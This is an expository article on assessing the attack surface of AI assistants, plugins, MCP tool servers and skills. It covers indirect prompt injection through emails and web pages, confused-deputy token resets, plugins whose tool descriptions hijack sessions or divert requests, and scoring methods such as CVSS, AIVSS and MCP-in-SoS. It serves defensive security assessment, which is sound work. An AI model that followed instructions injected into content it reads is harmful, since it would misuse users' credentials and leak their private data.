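# Measuring and reducing the attack surface of applications and plugins built around AI models

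## How applications and plugins are built around a model

A language model takes in text and produces text. To read a mailbox, run a command or look up a customer's order, it needs other software, such as a chat application, a browser extension, a support widget on a shop's website or a coding assistant. The host application is the program that sends text to the model, receives its answers and carries out the actions specified in those answers. Many hosts accept plugins, which are third-party add-ons that bring new data or new actions. OpenAI uses "plugin" for one kind of package, but in the wider sense the word also covers browser extensions, tool servers and skills.

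Every such piece adds to the system's attack surface, the points where an attacker could put data into the system, take data out of it, or control it. Long before chatbots existed, engineers reduced the attack surfaces of operating systems and web servers, mostly by running less code, blocking untrusted users' access to entry points, and turning off features that few people used. These methods still apply to software built around a model, but now a sentence can also act as a command. An assistant that reads an email may follow instructions written in it, which an ordinary mail program would not do.

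### One request, step by step

In an example from the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), a user asks an assistant to help them prepare for tomorrow's meeting. That one request may lead to calls that check the calendar, find recent Slack messages and related emails, and read documents in Google Drive.

Before the user types anything, the host starts assembling the context, the running text from which the model works. It begins with the system instructions, in which the host's developer sets out the assistant's role and rules. It then adds the tool descriptions, which give each tool's name, a few sentences on what it does, and the parameters it takes. The plugin's author writes these descriptions, and they go into the same context as the developer's rules. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) examined OpenAI's first plugin system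 and found two descriptions in each plugin's manifest, one for people and one for the model. The two can differ, so a reviewer who reads only the store page does not know what the model will read. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a study of tool servers on the public internet, traces several classes of flaw to agents taking tool descriptions as trusted context and then generating the arguments for real function calls.

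Next comes the user's message, which the user controls and which normally starts the run. Some runs start without one. OpenAI's help page *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes plugins that respond to events, such as a document changing or someone replying in a thread, so another person's edit can start a run on the user's account.

The model now produces its first answer, a request for a tool that contains the tool's name and the arguments to send. Iqbal and colleagues followed this step in ChatGPT. The model picked a plugin by its description, worked out from the plugin's specification which data to send, and could add details the user had not typed, such as their country and state. The arguments are therefore a point where data can leave the system, even without an attacker. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), explains that a model can only emit text, and that another process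 has to follow the instructions in that text. That process is ordinary code in the host, so it can't be persuaded by clever wording. It can check the request against a rule, ask the user to confirm it, or refuse it.

If the host goes ahead, the tool runs. This is the first step that uses anyone's authority, which may come from the user's own Google sign-in, a company's service account, or the operating-system account under which the program runs. The tool receives a valid credential and a well-formed request, but it cannot determine whose words led to that request.

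When the tools return results, the host adds them to the context, and the model produces another answer, which may be another tool call. Whoever sent the invitation wrote the calendar entry, anyone may have written the email, and a dozen colleagues may have edited the shared document. After two or three rounds, the context contains text from the developer, several plugin authors, the user, the user's colleagues and perhaps a stranger, but the next call still uses the user's credentials.

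An application should distrust the model's final answer as much as its inputs. Include Security's *LLMs in Applications*, a guide by a security testing firm, treats the model as a trust boundary in both directions. If a web page displays the model's output without encoding it, an attacker who can influence that output may get a script to run in the reader's browser. If the host copies the output into a system command, which the firm advises against ever doing, the attacker may get code to run on the server.

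### Why ordinary software security does not cover the case

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed fragments of a query into web forms and careless programs ran them. The fix was to send the query and the values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that models can have an equivalent. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* reviews current defences, which include detecting suspicious text, training models to prioritise instructions over text that only looks like an instruction, and marking which parts of the input are data. The NCSC argues that all of them try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has no such distinction. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* puts this more bluntly,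 saying that inside a model there is only ever a "next token", and that the problem may never be fully solved in the way SQL injection can be. These defences can still lower the attack success rate, the share of test attacks that reach their goal, but the NCSC's argument is a reason not to rely on them alone.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the user types the text, for example to make a shop's chatbot disclose its internal discount rules. In indirect injection, the text is in content the model reads, such as a hidden line in a CV that makes a screening assistant recommend the applicant. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, it reported that its testers had already found ways for plugins, if released without safeguards, to carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent email.

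The NCSC would prefer people to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In a constructed example from Include Security, a support chatbot can answer questions from public documents and call an account service that resets a user's security token. The system instructions tell the model to let people reset only their own tokens. One user lies about who wanted the reset, the model accepts the lie, and the service resets another customer's token. The account service never checked that the token belonged to the person signed in. That check belongs in the service, so better wording in the instructions would not fix the problem.

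The firm prefers to remove the function and have the chatbot explain how to reset a token. If the chatbot must keep the function, the model should supply only the name of the action. The application adds the signed-in user's credential to a part of the request that the model cannot read or alter, the service checks that credential, and the user confirms the action outside the chat. This prevents a dishonest user from doing anything through the chatbot that they could not do without it.

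The example rests on a working rule for assessors, which is to assume that anyone who can use the model has access to everything it can read or do. Indirect injection extends the rule to people who never open the application, because they may gain the same access by writing something the model reads. The rule overstates what attackers will achieve, since many attempts fail, but it is sound for planning because nobody can tell beforehand which attempts will work.

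It also makes the old principle of *least privilege* more important. Under this principle, each component gets only the access its task needs. The meeting assistant only needs to read the calendar, so it should not be able to delete entries. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, recommends read-only access where possible and separate accounts with narrowly scoped keys for plugins, instead of personal or administrator accounts.

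Some kinds of access are more dangerous together than separately. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Willison (2025) used the term *lethal trifecta* for one such combination, a system that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. An assistant that searches a private mailbox, reads mail from strangers and can send replies has all three, so a stranger's email could get it to send out the mailbox's contents. Removing any one of the three closes this route to data theft, but the system can still be dangerous in other ways. For example, an agent that reads untrusted content and can delete files can do damage without sending anything out.

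### The forms a wrapper takes

How much an injected instruction can do depends on where the software around the model runs and whose authority it borrows.

| Form | Where it runs | Whose authority it uses | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client application, such as a desktop chat program or coding assistant | The user's machine, the provider's servers, or both | The user's, as far as the user has signed in and granted access | Operating-system limits and the host's own approval rules |
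| Browser extension | Inside the user's browser | The user's logged-in web sessions | The powers listed in its manifest file |
| Website chatbot plugin | The company's site and often a supplier's servers | The site's own keys and service accounts, on behalf of visitors | Whatever checks the site's back end makes |
| Local tool server | A process on the user's machine | The user's operating-system account | Very little, unless someone adds a sandbox |
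| Remote tool server | Its operator's infrastructure | The access the user grants it, plus the operator's own credentials | The network boundary, and a login if the operator requires one |
| Skill | In the agent's context; its scripts run wherever the agent runs code | The powers the agent already has | Nothing of its own |

Tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that ChatGPT, Claude and many other products support. MCP defines three roles. The *host* is the AI application, which manages permissions and consent and holds the full conversation. A *client* is a connector inside the host that communicates with exactly one server, and is unrelated to a client application. A *server* is the program that offers tools and data. *Architecture* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, states that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation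 or see into one another, and makes the host responsible for enforcing this.

That isolation stops a weather server from reading a mail server's traffic. However, text from both servers still enters the model's context, where a sentence returned by the weather server can lead the model to call the mail server. The host controls whether this can happen, and conforming to the protocol does not guarantee that it prevents it. An assessor therefore has to find out how the particular host handles such calls.

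Local and remote servers carry different risks. Padilla describes a local server as running under the user's identity, with access to their files and environment, but unreachable from other machines on the network. A remote server doesn't need access to the user's disk, but strangers may be able to call it directly, without going through a model. The specification makes OAuth, the usual standard for delegated login, optional. Of the 414 public servers Padilla tested in July 2026, 91.8% lacked it. That figure probably overstates the share for all remote servers, since outsiders can test an open server more easily than a closed one.

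OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* defines a skill as a folder with a file of instructions, plus scripts, templates or reference material where needed. The agent loads the skill in stages, so that only the part it needs enters the context (*SkillProbe*, 2026). Unlike the other components, a skill has no separate process to confine and no permission list to inspect. A skill that is nearly harmless in an agent that can only chat is a serious risk in one that can run commands.

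Whatever form a plugin takes, somebody else wrote it. A product's *supply chain* is everyone whose code, text or service goes into it. When the developer of a tool server publishes a bad update, every assistant connected to that server gets it. OpenAI's developer guide presents a plugin author's ability to change the server's behaviour independently as an advantage. It is one for the author, but it also means the plugin may have changed since someone approved it. The Isle of Man centre adds that a malicious plugin can inherit whatever access the assistant has. OpenAI reviews "Verified" plugins for quality, reliability and usefulness, but tells organisations that the badge does not replace their own security review.

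### From ChatGPT plugins to skills

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on March 23, 2023, with a dozen outside companies supplying the first ones. Each was a web service with a manifest and a specification of its functions. OpenAI also hosted two plugins itself and restricted what both could do. The web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code interpreter ran without internet access. Iqbal and colleagues counted 268 plugins in the store in June 2023. According to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*, users could not start new plugin conversations after March 19, 2024, and could continue old ones only until April 9.

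Plugins were replaced by GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that can call outside services through "actions". Iqbal and colleagues note that actions kept a structure similar to that of plugins. OpenAI is now retiring GPTs too. Personal accounts can no longer create them, according to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*. OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces* gives December 11, 2026 as the standard retirement date, and February 11, 2027 for US government (FedRAMP) workspaces and those with an approved deferral.

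Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. At first, Anthropic supported local servers in the Claude desktop application and promised to add tools for remote ones (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). A year later, it gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation. Soria Parra (2025) reported 97 million monthly downloads of the development kits and 10,000 active servers (*MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*). By July 2026, the maintainers were reporting close to half a billion downloads a month in their release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

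That release made the protocol stateless, so each request carries everything a server needs to process it. If a server must remember something between calls, the maintainers suggest giving the model an explicit handle to pass back as an argument. The handle is then in the model's context alongside untrusted text, so the server should check who is presenting it and not accept it as proof of identity.

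Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a package, because automated builds fetch the same one repeatedly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives better evidence of everyday use, reporting more than 950 servers in Claude's directory and millions of daily users. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, but gives no absolute number. Server counts vary widely with the method. Padilla cites internet scans that found more than 21,000 public endpoints by May 2026, but confirmed only 640 working production servers by direct contact, and 41.6% of those seen in one round were gone three days later.

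Skills came last. Anthropic published them as an open specification in 2025, and they have multiplied faster than anyone can review them. *Context Matters* (2026), a study from March, gathered 238,180 distinct skills from marketplaces and GitHub, and by May *SkillsVote* (2026) was using a corpus on the order of a million. Anyone can publish a skill, so these totals measure supply, and most of the skills may have few or no users. Large companies publish them too. *@skills* (2026) lists 138 official skills from Amazon's cloud division and 92 from Google.

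OpenAI has since returned to the term "plugin". *In ChatGPT Codex merge, OpenAI combines apps and plugins*, by the software vendor Alpic, describes how OpenAI merged its ChatGPT apps directory, which opened in December 2025, with a separate set of plugins for its coding agent Codex. A ChatGPT plugin is now a bundle that may hold skills, connected apps and interactive extensions, and ChatGPT uses an installed plugin automatically when it seems relevant. A 2023 security review of "ChatGPT plugins" therefore describes something different from what users install today.

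### Attack surface, vulnerability and risk

An application's attack surface includes the functions connected to its model, whether or not they have flaws. In Include Security's example, the token reset function became part of the chatbot's attack surface as soon as the developer connected it. The vulnerability was a missing check in the account service. Adding that check removes the vulnerability but leaves the attack surface unchanged, while disconnecting the function removes the vulnerability and also reduces the attack surface.

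Risk is a judgement about how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and it depends on facts outside the code. The same missing check matters much more in a public chatbot whose token gives access to customers' payment records than in one that serves five employees and whose token opens a lunch menu. A clean vulnerability scan therefore does not show how much of the company's data the assistant can reach, and reducing the number of entry points does not limit the damage an attacker can do through one that remains. Scoring methods for attack surfaces are meant to account for some of this by weighting each entry point by the harm it permits and the effort it takes to use.

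## Listing the ways in and out, and scoring them

An assessor starts by listing every place where data crosses the application's boundary. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, define exactly what belongs on this list. They worked mostly with mail and file servers, but their definitions fit an assistant well once the assessor adds the paths that run through the model.

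A hypothetical mail-and-web assistant runs as a browser extension. It reads any page the user opens, reads and sends the user's mail, and accepts messages from other extensions. It saves notes through a local tool server that can run shell commands, and it has a settings page behind a login. Its model runs on a provider's servers.

### What belongs on the list

The assessor first draws a boundary around the system, leaving the user, other programs and the stored data they share outside it. In Manadhata and Wing's model, the user is the adversary, so a method stays on the list even if only friendly people are supposed to call it.

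A *direct entry point* is a method (a function in the program's code) that takes in data from outside. The method may receive the data from an outside caller, read it from storage, or get it back from another system it calls. Results from other systems are easy to overlook because the application requested them, but when the assistant fetches mail, for example, strangers wrote much of the text it receives.

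A *direct exit point* is a method that returns data to an outside caller, writes to storage (even just a log file), or passes data to another system. One method can be both an entry and an exit point. For example, fetching a web page sends out an address and brings back text. Similarly, calling the provider's model sends out the whole context and brings back an answer that may name a tool to run.

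An *indirect* entry or exit point is a method that exchanges data with the outside only through other methods. In Manadhata and Wing's example, one method of a web server receives a user's login details and passes them to a method in the authentication module. The authentication method is an indirect entry point, so it also belongs on the list.

*Channels* are the connections outsiders use to reach these methods, such as network sockets and named pipes. The assistant has a message channel to other extensions, connections to the mail service and the model provider, and whatever port or pipe the notes server uses. OWASP, an application security nonprofit, warns that many MCP servers listen on all of a machine's network interfaces, so anyone on the same local network can connect. The assessor should therefore record the address the notes server listens on, rather than just "local".

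*Untrusted data items* are data that persist between runs and that a direct entry point reads or a direct exit point writes. Typical examples are files, cookies and database records. In the assistant, they are the mailbox, the notes, any saved conversations and the settings. These items can carry content from one session to another. If the assistant saves a sentence from a hostile web page as a note today, that sentence can enter the context next week.

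The attack surface is a triple, ⟨M, C, I⟩, where M is the set of entry and exit points, C the set of channels and I the set of untrusted data items. One system has a larger attack surface than a similar one if its three sets include everything in the other's, plus at least one more item. Manadhata and Wing prove that, other things being equal, the system with the larger attack surface also allows more potential attacks. They define a potential attack as any sequence of steps, harmful or not, in which data enters or leaves the system.

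This comparison needs no weights. If version 2 of an assistant keeps all of version 1 and adds a tool, its attack surface has grown, no matter how risky anyone thinks the tool is. But the definition can't be used to rank two versions when each has something the other lacks, as is usual when someone has to choose between two products.

Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, listed the ways in and out of two IMAP servers, which give mail programs access to mailboxes, and two FTP servers, which transfer files. They searched the source code for methods that call the standard library functions for reading and writing, and noted what privilege each method ran with and whether callers had to log in first. A method that could run under two combinations of privilege and access got two entries. To find channels and files, they ran each program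 and watched what it opened. They counted every file twice, once for reading and once for writing, because the access rights can differ.

Lists made this way are incomplete. Watching a program reveals only what it opens during that time, so a plugin that contacts a second address once a month will probably be missed. Manadhata and colleagues also had no tool to trace indirect entry points automatically. They listed a few for the IMAP servers and none for the FTP servers, and they describe their measurements as under-approximations.

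### Paths that run through the model

Indirect paths are a bigger problem in an assistant. In ordinary code, data gets from one method to another through a call that a programmer wrote and a patient reader can find. In the hypothetical assistant, no such call connects the mail function to the shell, and text gets from one to the other only through the model. The source code shows that every tool is connected to the model, but not which text will lead to which tool.

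Manadhata and Wing's formal definition of an indirect entry point fits AI assistants well. A method is an indirect entry point only if it shares a data item with an earlier method that received outside data, and the earlier method leaves the system in a state where the later one can run. In an assistant, the shared data item is the context, and after each tool result the host can normally run any enabled tool next.

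A cautious assessor therefore treats every tool the model can call as an indirect entry point for every source of text in the same context. The example has five sources: web pages, mail, messages from other extensions, stored notes and the notes tool's own description. The model can call four functions, which read a page, read mail, send mail and use the notes tool. That makes twenty pairs to check. The assessor should cross off a pair only if code in the host blocks it, for example by refusing to run a shell command without the user's approval.

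An assessor should list and score exit points in the same way, and assume that any function that passes arguments outside can send out anything the model has read in that session.

### Checking the list for gaps

An assessor who considers only one kind of attacker, such as a stranger sending email, will tend to find only the entry points that attacker would use. Iqbal and colleagues instead looked for attacks between pairs of parties. They listed what users, plugins and the platform running the model can each do, and asked how each could use those abilities against another. They then read the manifests and specifications of the plugins in OpenAI's 2023 store, tested those that looked risky, and revised their list of attacks as they went.

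Researchers looking at the attack surface between plugins and users found 35 plugins that could collect excessive data, for instance by asking for the user's whole query when a few keywords would do. Two plugins for managing servers needed access to the user's machines, and one of them asked users to type their password or private key into the chat. An inventory should therefore list everything each tool asks for, including what it asks users to provide in the chat.

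Six plugins could take over a session through the interface between plugins and the platform. One of them, AMZPRO, helped users write product descriptions for Amazon, and its own description told the model always to reply in English. Once AMZPRO was enabled, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even though the user had written in another language and never used the plugin. A tool description is therefore an entry point as soon as someone enables the plugin.

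Twelve plugins could also divert requests meant for a different plugin or service. Lexi Shopper, which recommended products from Amazon and had "Amazon" in its description, received shopping requests even when the user asked for no third-party service. In another test, the user had two plugins for the same shop and named the shop's own, Tira, but the request went to the other plugin, along with whatever the user had typed.

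The counts are of plugins that could do these things. Iqbal and colleagues point out that bugs or careless design may explain many of them, and the product they studied no longer exists, so the figures are little evidence of how common such plugins are now. The pairs are still useful as a checklist. For each pair, in both directions, the assessor identifies the inventory entry that the attack would go through. If there isn't one, the inventory has a gap. Attacks by the platform on a plugin are easy to overlook, but Iqbal and colleagues include them. A platform could log the data that a plugin returns, or send the plugin "ghost requests" to collect more.

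The framework has no pair for the user and the platform, so it omits a user who types an injection against the host's rules and a provider that keeps more of the conversation than the user expects. It includes outsiders only when they take over one of the three parties, so it misses the standard case of indirect prompt injection, in which someone emails the user without taking over any party. An assessor should add outsiders as a fourth party. Where several people share an assistant's memory or documents, the assessor should also add a pair for one user against another.

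### From a weighted count to a ratio

A finished list may have dozens of entries of very different importance. Michael Howard of Microsoft addressed this problem for Windows with a score he called the Relative Attack Surface Quotient. He listed the features that attackers often used, such as running services, open sockets and enabled guest accounts, and weighted each kind by how likely it was to attract an attack. The score was the sum of each kind's count multiplied by its weight, so a kind with weight 0.8 that occurred ten times would add 8.

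Howard, Jonathan Pincus and Wing used twenty such features to score seven versions of Windows, according to Manadhata and Wing. By their scores, Windows 2000 had a smaller attack surface than Windows NT, and Windows Server 2003 had the smallest of all. The scores matched the versions' reputations and how well they had withstood worms such as Code Red and Nimda.

However, the method depended on Howard's knowledge of Windows. When Manadhata and Wing tried it on four versions of Linux, they identified fourteen features from security bulletins but found no systematic way to weight them, so they weighted them equally. A new kind of software is even harder to assess, because there is no long record of attacks from which to choose the features.

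Manadhata and Wing therefore start from the inventory, and weight each entry by its *damage potential-effort ratio*. Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do through the resource. For a method they estimate it from the privilege with which the method runs, for a channel from its protocol, and for stored data from its type. Effort is the work of getting the access rights needed to use the resource. A method that runs as the system's administrator and accepts calls from anyone has a high ratio, and the same method behind a login has a lower one. They then add up the ratios in each of the three sets:

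attack surface measurement = ⟨ Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d) ⟩

Here der is the damage potential-effort ratio, and m, c and d range over the methods, channels and data items. The result is three numbers, which Manadhata and Wing do not add together.

In ordinary risk analysis, each term would also include the probability that the resource has a flaw an attacker can exploit. Manadhata and Wing set every probability to 1 because nobody can predict which methods have undiscovered flaws, and they prefer to assume that all of them do. This assumption is pessimistic for well-tested server code but closer to the truth for text that a model reads, since no known defence reliably stops a model from following instructions in it.

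In Manadhata and Wing's method, users choose the numbers themselves. They rank the privilege levels and access rights, then give each a value that reflects relative harm or effort, so a level that allows three times the damage gets three times the number. Manadhata and Wing call this choice subjective and say it can't be automated. Their own estimates cover only technical harm, such as an attacker gaining administrator privilege, and not the money a company might lose.

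### How far to trust the numbers

Manadhata and colleagues scored privilege on their four servers as 5 for an administrator ("root") and 3 for an ordinary user. They scored the effort of gaining access as 1 without a login and 3 after a login.

| Server | Methods | Channels | Stored data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier-IMAP 4.0.1 | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus 2.2.10 (IMAP) | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |
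| ProFTPD 1.2.10 | 312.99 | 1.00 | 18.90 |
| Wu-FTPD 2.6.2 | 392.33 | 1.00 | 17.60 |

Two of these figures don't match the counts and weights printed beside them, which give 473.67 for Courier's methods and 322.00 for ProFTPD's. The servers rank in the same order with either set of figures.

Cyrus does better than Courier on methods and stored data but worse on channels. Manadhata and colleagues leave it to the administrator to decide which dimension matters most on a particular machine. An administrator worried about attackers gaining higher privileges would look at methods and choose Cyrus.

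Manadhata and colleagues also tested different weights. Courier has far more entry and exit points than Cyrus, and it scored worse on methods under almost any weights. The two FTP servers have nearly the same number, 107 and 109, so the weights decided the result. With a gap of 2 between one privilege level and the next, and 17 between levels of access rights, ProFTPD scored 349.7 and Wu-FTPD 444.6. With gaps of 17 and 6, ProFTPD scored 1,785.3 and Wu-FTPD 1,672.1, which reversed the ranking. The researchers recommend medium gaps for privilege and medium or high ones for access rights, so that both affect the result. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle which server is safer. An assessor whose ranking depends on the weights should report that instead of picking a winner.

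Manadhata and colleagues surveyed twenty experienced Linux administrators to validate the method. Nineteen agreed that methods are a proper dimension of the attack surface, nineteen agreed about channels, and seventeen agreed about stored data. Fourteen agreed that the damage potential-effort ratio indicates how likely attackers are to use a resource. Only nine thought that a channel's protocol, or a data item's type, indicates damage potential. Some of the others argued that the harm depends on the method that processes the data, and the researchers suggest it may be best to give all channels and data items the same damage potential. For a small assistant, this saves work because the assessor can concentrate on weighting the methods.

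They also analysed 202 observations from 110 Microsoft security bulletins from 2004 to 2006. Microsoft tended to rate a flaw as more severe when the method ran with more privilege, and less severe when an attacker needed more access rights, and both relationships were statistically significant. But Microsoft bases its ratings on impact and difficulty of exploitation, so this mostly confirms that its staff and the metric's designers consider the same factors. Neither study tests whether systems with higher scores suffer more successful attacks. Manadhata and colleagues say they did not validate the measurement results, and leave the comparison with real attacks to future work.

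Some anecdotal evidence comes from real attacks. The Sasser worm used a flaw in an interface that anyone could reach in Windows 2000 and XP. Microsoft had limited the interface to local administrators in Windows Server 2003, which in the metric's terms raised the attacker's effort, and the worm did not affect that version. Manadhata and Wing also report that most of the security patches they examined in open-source programs such as Firefox and ProFTP lowered the measurement. These findings are good evidence for restricting access to a particular function, but weaker evidence that a program with a total of 313 is safer than one with 392.

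Manadhata and Wing also give a counterexample to their own metric. System A has 1,000 entry points, each with a ratio of 1, and system B has a single entry point with a ratio of 999. A scores 1,000 and B scores 999, so A is slightly worse by the metric, although most people would think B far more dangerous. They respond that the metric is only for comparing similar systems, such as two FTP servers, whose ratios fall in the same range.

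That answer is less convincing for assistants. Two versions of the same assistant can differ by one tool, which may be a shell. Manadhata and Wing treat one powerful function among many trivial ones as an extreme case that they don't expect in practice, but it is normal for assistants. The simplest remedy is to report the largest ratios next to the total, so a reader sees the 999.

### Scoring the mail-and-web assistant

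The following example scores the hypothetical assistant on the methods dimension. The weights, from 1 to 5, are illustrative, and another assessor could defend different ones.

| Function | Damage / effort | Ratio | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read any page | 3 / 1 | 3 | Includes pages where the user is signed in; anyone can publish a page |
| Read mail | 4 / 1 | 4 | Covers the whole mailbox; anyone can send a message |
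| Send mail | 4 / 1 | 4 | Acts in the user's name; text in the context can prompt it |
| Messages from other extensions | 4 / 2 | 2 | Can start the assistant's functions; the attacker must control an installed extension |
| Notes tool with a shell | 5 / 1 | 5 | Runs commands as the user; text in the context can prompt it |
| Settings behind login | 4 / 4 | 1 | Can widen what the assistant may do; the attacker needs the user's login |
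| **Total** | | **19** | |

The effort score for the notes tool is based on the easiest route to it, which is writing an email. The tool accepts calls only from the host, so in ordinary software an attacker would first have to get control of the host, and the effort might be 4 or 5. Here the host passes on the model's calls, and the model reads email from strangers. An assessor who copied the access rights from the tool server's configuration would score the shell at about 1, the same as the settings page.

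The total of 19 is useful only for comparison with another version of this assistant, scored by the same person with the same weights. It is also sensitive to a single judgement. Someone who thinks a shell can do five times the damage of sending mail would rate the shell 20/1, and the total would be 34.

You also can't tell from the total whether the assistant has the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. With the same weights, an assistant that could only read and send mail would score 8 and have all three. An assistant with nineteen lookups of public reference data, each rated 1/1, would score 19 and have no private data. Better weights would not solve this, because the trifecta depends on which functions share a context. Each ratio describes a single function, and the sum is the same however the functions are connected.

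### CVSS, AIVSS and MCP-in-SoS

Assessors will also meet scores that rate something other than the attack surface. The most common is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10, according to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists the eleven choices that determine the base score in version 4.0. Five describe the attack, for example whether it works over a network and what privileges it needs. The other six describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in "subsequent" systems beyond it.

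According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) from FIRST, which maintains the standard, the CVSS base score measures severity, not risk. The score leaves out where the software runs and what it protects, though CVSS has optional metrics for a particular user's environment. More importantly for an inventory, CVSS scores only vulnerabilities, so it can rate a missing check on messages from other extensions but not the assistant's ability to send mail.

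FIRST also requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its *vector*, the string of choices behind it, so that others can see how they reached it. Assessors could do the same for attack surface scores, where the choices vary more from person to person.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adjusts a CVSS score for the agent in which the flaw occurs. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026, and the security vendor Spektion still gave that version number in the middle of the year. The assessor rates ten properties of the agent, including its autonomy, its tools, its memory and how far natural language controls it. Each gets 0, 0.5 or 1. Then:

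uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no mitigation, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to gradually shift a long-running assistant's goal until the assistant gives inaccurate results. The flaw has a CVSS score of 2.1. The ten factors add up to 6.5, so the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and the final score is 7.1. OWASP concludes that the way to lower such a score is to limit the agent, for instance by giving it less autonomy or a shorter memory, and that patching the flaw alone would achieve little.

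This is a sound conclusion about agents, but the formula has odd effects. The uplift fills the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it is largest where the original flaw is mildest. The assistant in that example has no relevant tools, yet it gets the largest uplift of OWASP's ten examples. An agent with nine of the ten possible factor points and broad access to internal systems gets only 0.5, because its flaw already scored 9.4. The ten CVSS scores also range from Low to Critical, but after the adjustment seven are Critical and three are High, which doesn't help much in deciding what to fix first.

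By contrast, the mitigation factor lowers scores. The part in brackets cannot exceed 10, and strong mitigation multiplies it by 0.67, so the result is at most 6.7, which is Medium. Whether someone rates the mitigation as "strong" can therefore affect the score more than all ten factors together. OWASP requires evidence that such mitigations work under real conditions, and describes the 0.67 as provisional.

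AIVSS doesn't detect the trifecta either. Under the tools factor, an agent whose tools are all read-only scores 0. An assistant that can read a mailbox and fetch web pages would therefore score 0 on this factor, although a request for a page can carry private data in its URL. OWASP tells assessors to treat two scores in the same severity band as equivalent and not to average scores across findings, because the steps between scores are not equal.

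Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, score the source code of tool servers. They collected 222 MCP servers written in Python, each with more than 100 stars on GitHub, and ran static analysis on them. They matched the findings to two public catalogues from MITRE, a US nonprofit. One lists types of weakness in software (CWE) and the other lists patterns of attack (CAPEC). For each type of weakness they multiplied five values from the catalogues:

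risk = (likelihood of attack × likelihood of exploit × number of ways to introduce the weakness) × (typical severity × number of consequences)

A server's score combines an average of these risks, weighted toward the severe ones, with the logarithm of the number of findings. Kumar and colleagues found at least one weakness in 191 servers, or 86% of the total. Missing authorization was the most common type, accounting for 30.4% of nearly 16,000 findings. Of the 191 servers, 47.6% scored in the High band and 18.3% in Very High.

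Kumar and colleagues rescaled the scores of the 191 servers so that the lowest got 0 and the highest 100, then cut the scale into five equal bands. The bands are therefore relative to the sample. Adding one much worse server could move others from High to Medium without any change to their code, so "High" isn't a suitable threshold for approval.

Kumar and colleagues assign risk values to types of weakness rather than particular cases, so every missing authorization check gets 33.3 out of 100, whether the unprotected function reads the weather or deletes files. More than three quarters of the CWE entries also give no likelihood of exploit, so they filled gaps with values from related entries. Incorrect authorization, one of their three highest-risk types at 75.0, got its values this way.

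Kumar and colleagues exclude the effects of prompt injection on the model, which is the largest omission for an assistant. They give the CWE type closest to the confused deputy a score of 5.0 out of 100, but acknowledge this may understate the danger because the harm depends on what the server can reach. They also report that 87% of servers with weaknesses in their tools had weaknesses in access control or transport, and they interpret this as a common route of attack. But missing authorization alone affected 154 of the 191 servers (81%), so the rate would be high in almost any group of these servers.

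| Method | What it rates | What it leaves out | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manadhata and Wing's metric | Everything an attacker can reach in one system, flawed or not | How functions combine; which flaws exist | Comparing versions of one application under fixed weights |
| CVSS v4.0 base score | The severity of one known vulnerability | Functions that work as intended; the setting | Deciding which flaws to fix first |
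| AIVSS v0.8 | One vulnerability in a particular agent | Which data and outlets the agent brings together | Finding cases where limiting the agent matters more than a patch |
| MCP-in-SoS | Types of weakness in a tool server's code | Prompt injection; what the server can reach in use | Picking servers for closer review from a large collection |

### When a table of capabilities is better

All four methods reduce a system or a flaw to a few numbers, and for a single assistant with six functions there is little need to. The assessor can write down what each function can do and let the people who must decide read it. For the mail-and-web assistant, the table looks like this:

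| Function | Reaches private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Can send data out | Can change or delete things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read any page | Yes, where the user is signed in | Yes | No | No |
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Send mail | No | No | Yes | Yes, a sent message is final |
| Messages from other extensions | Through the assistant's other functions | Yes | Possibly, in replies | Through the assistant's other functions |
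| Notes tool with a shell | Yes, the user's files | Yes, from saved notes | Yes | Yes |
| Settings behind login | No | No | No | Yes, including the assistant's own limits |

The first three columns of answers are the parts of the lethal trifecta. The functions for reading and sending mail together cover all three, and the notes tool covers all three by itself. The answers also show that removing the send function would still leave the shell as a way out, which can't be inferred from a drop in the total from 19 to 15.

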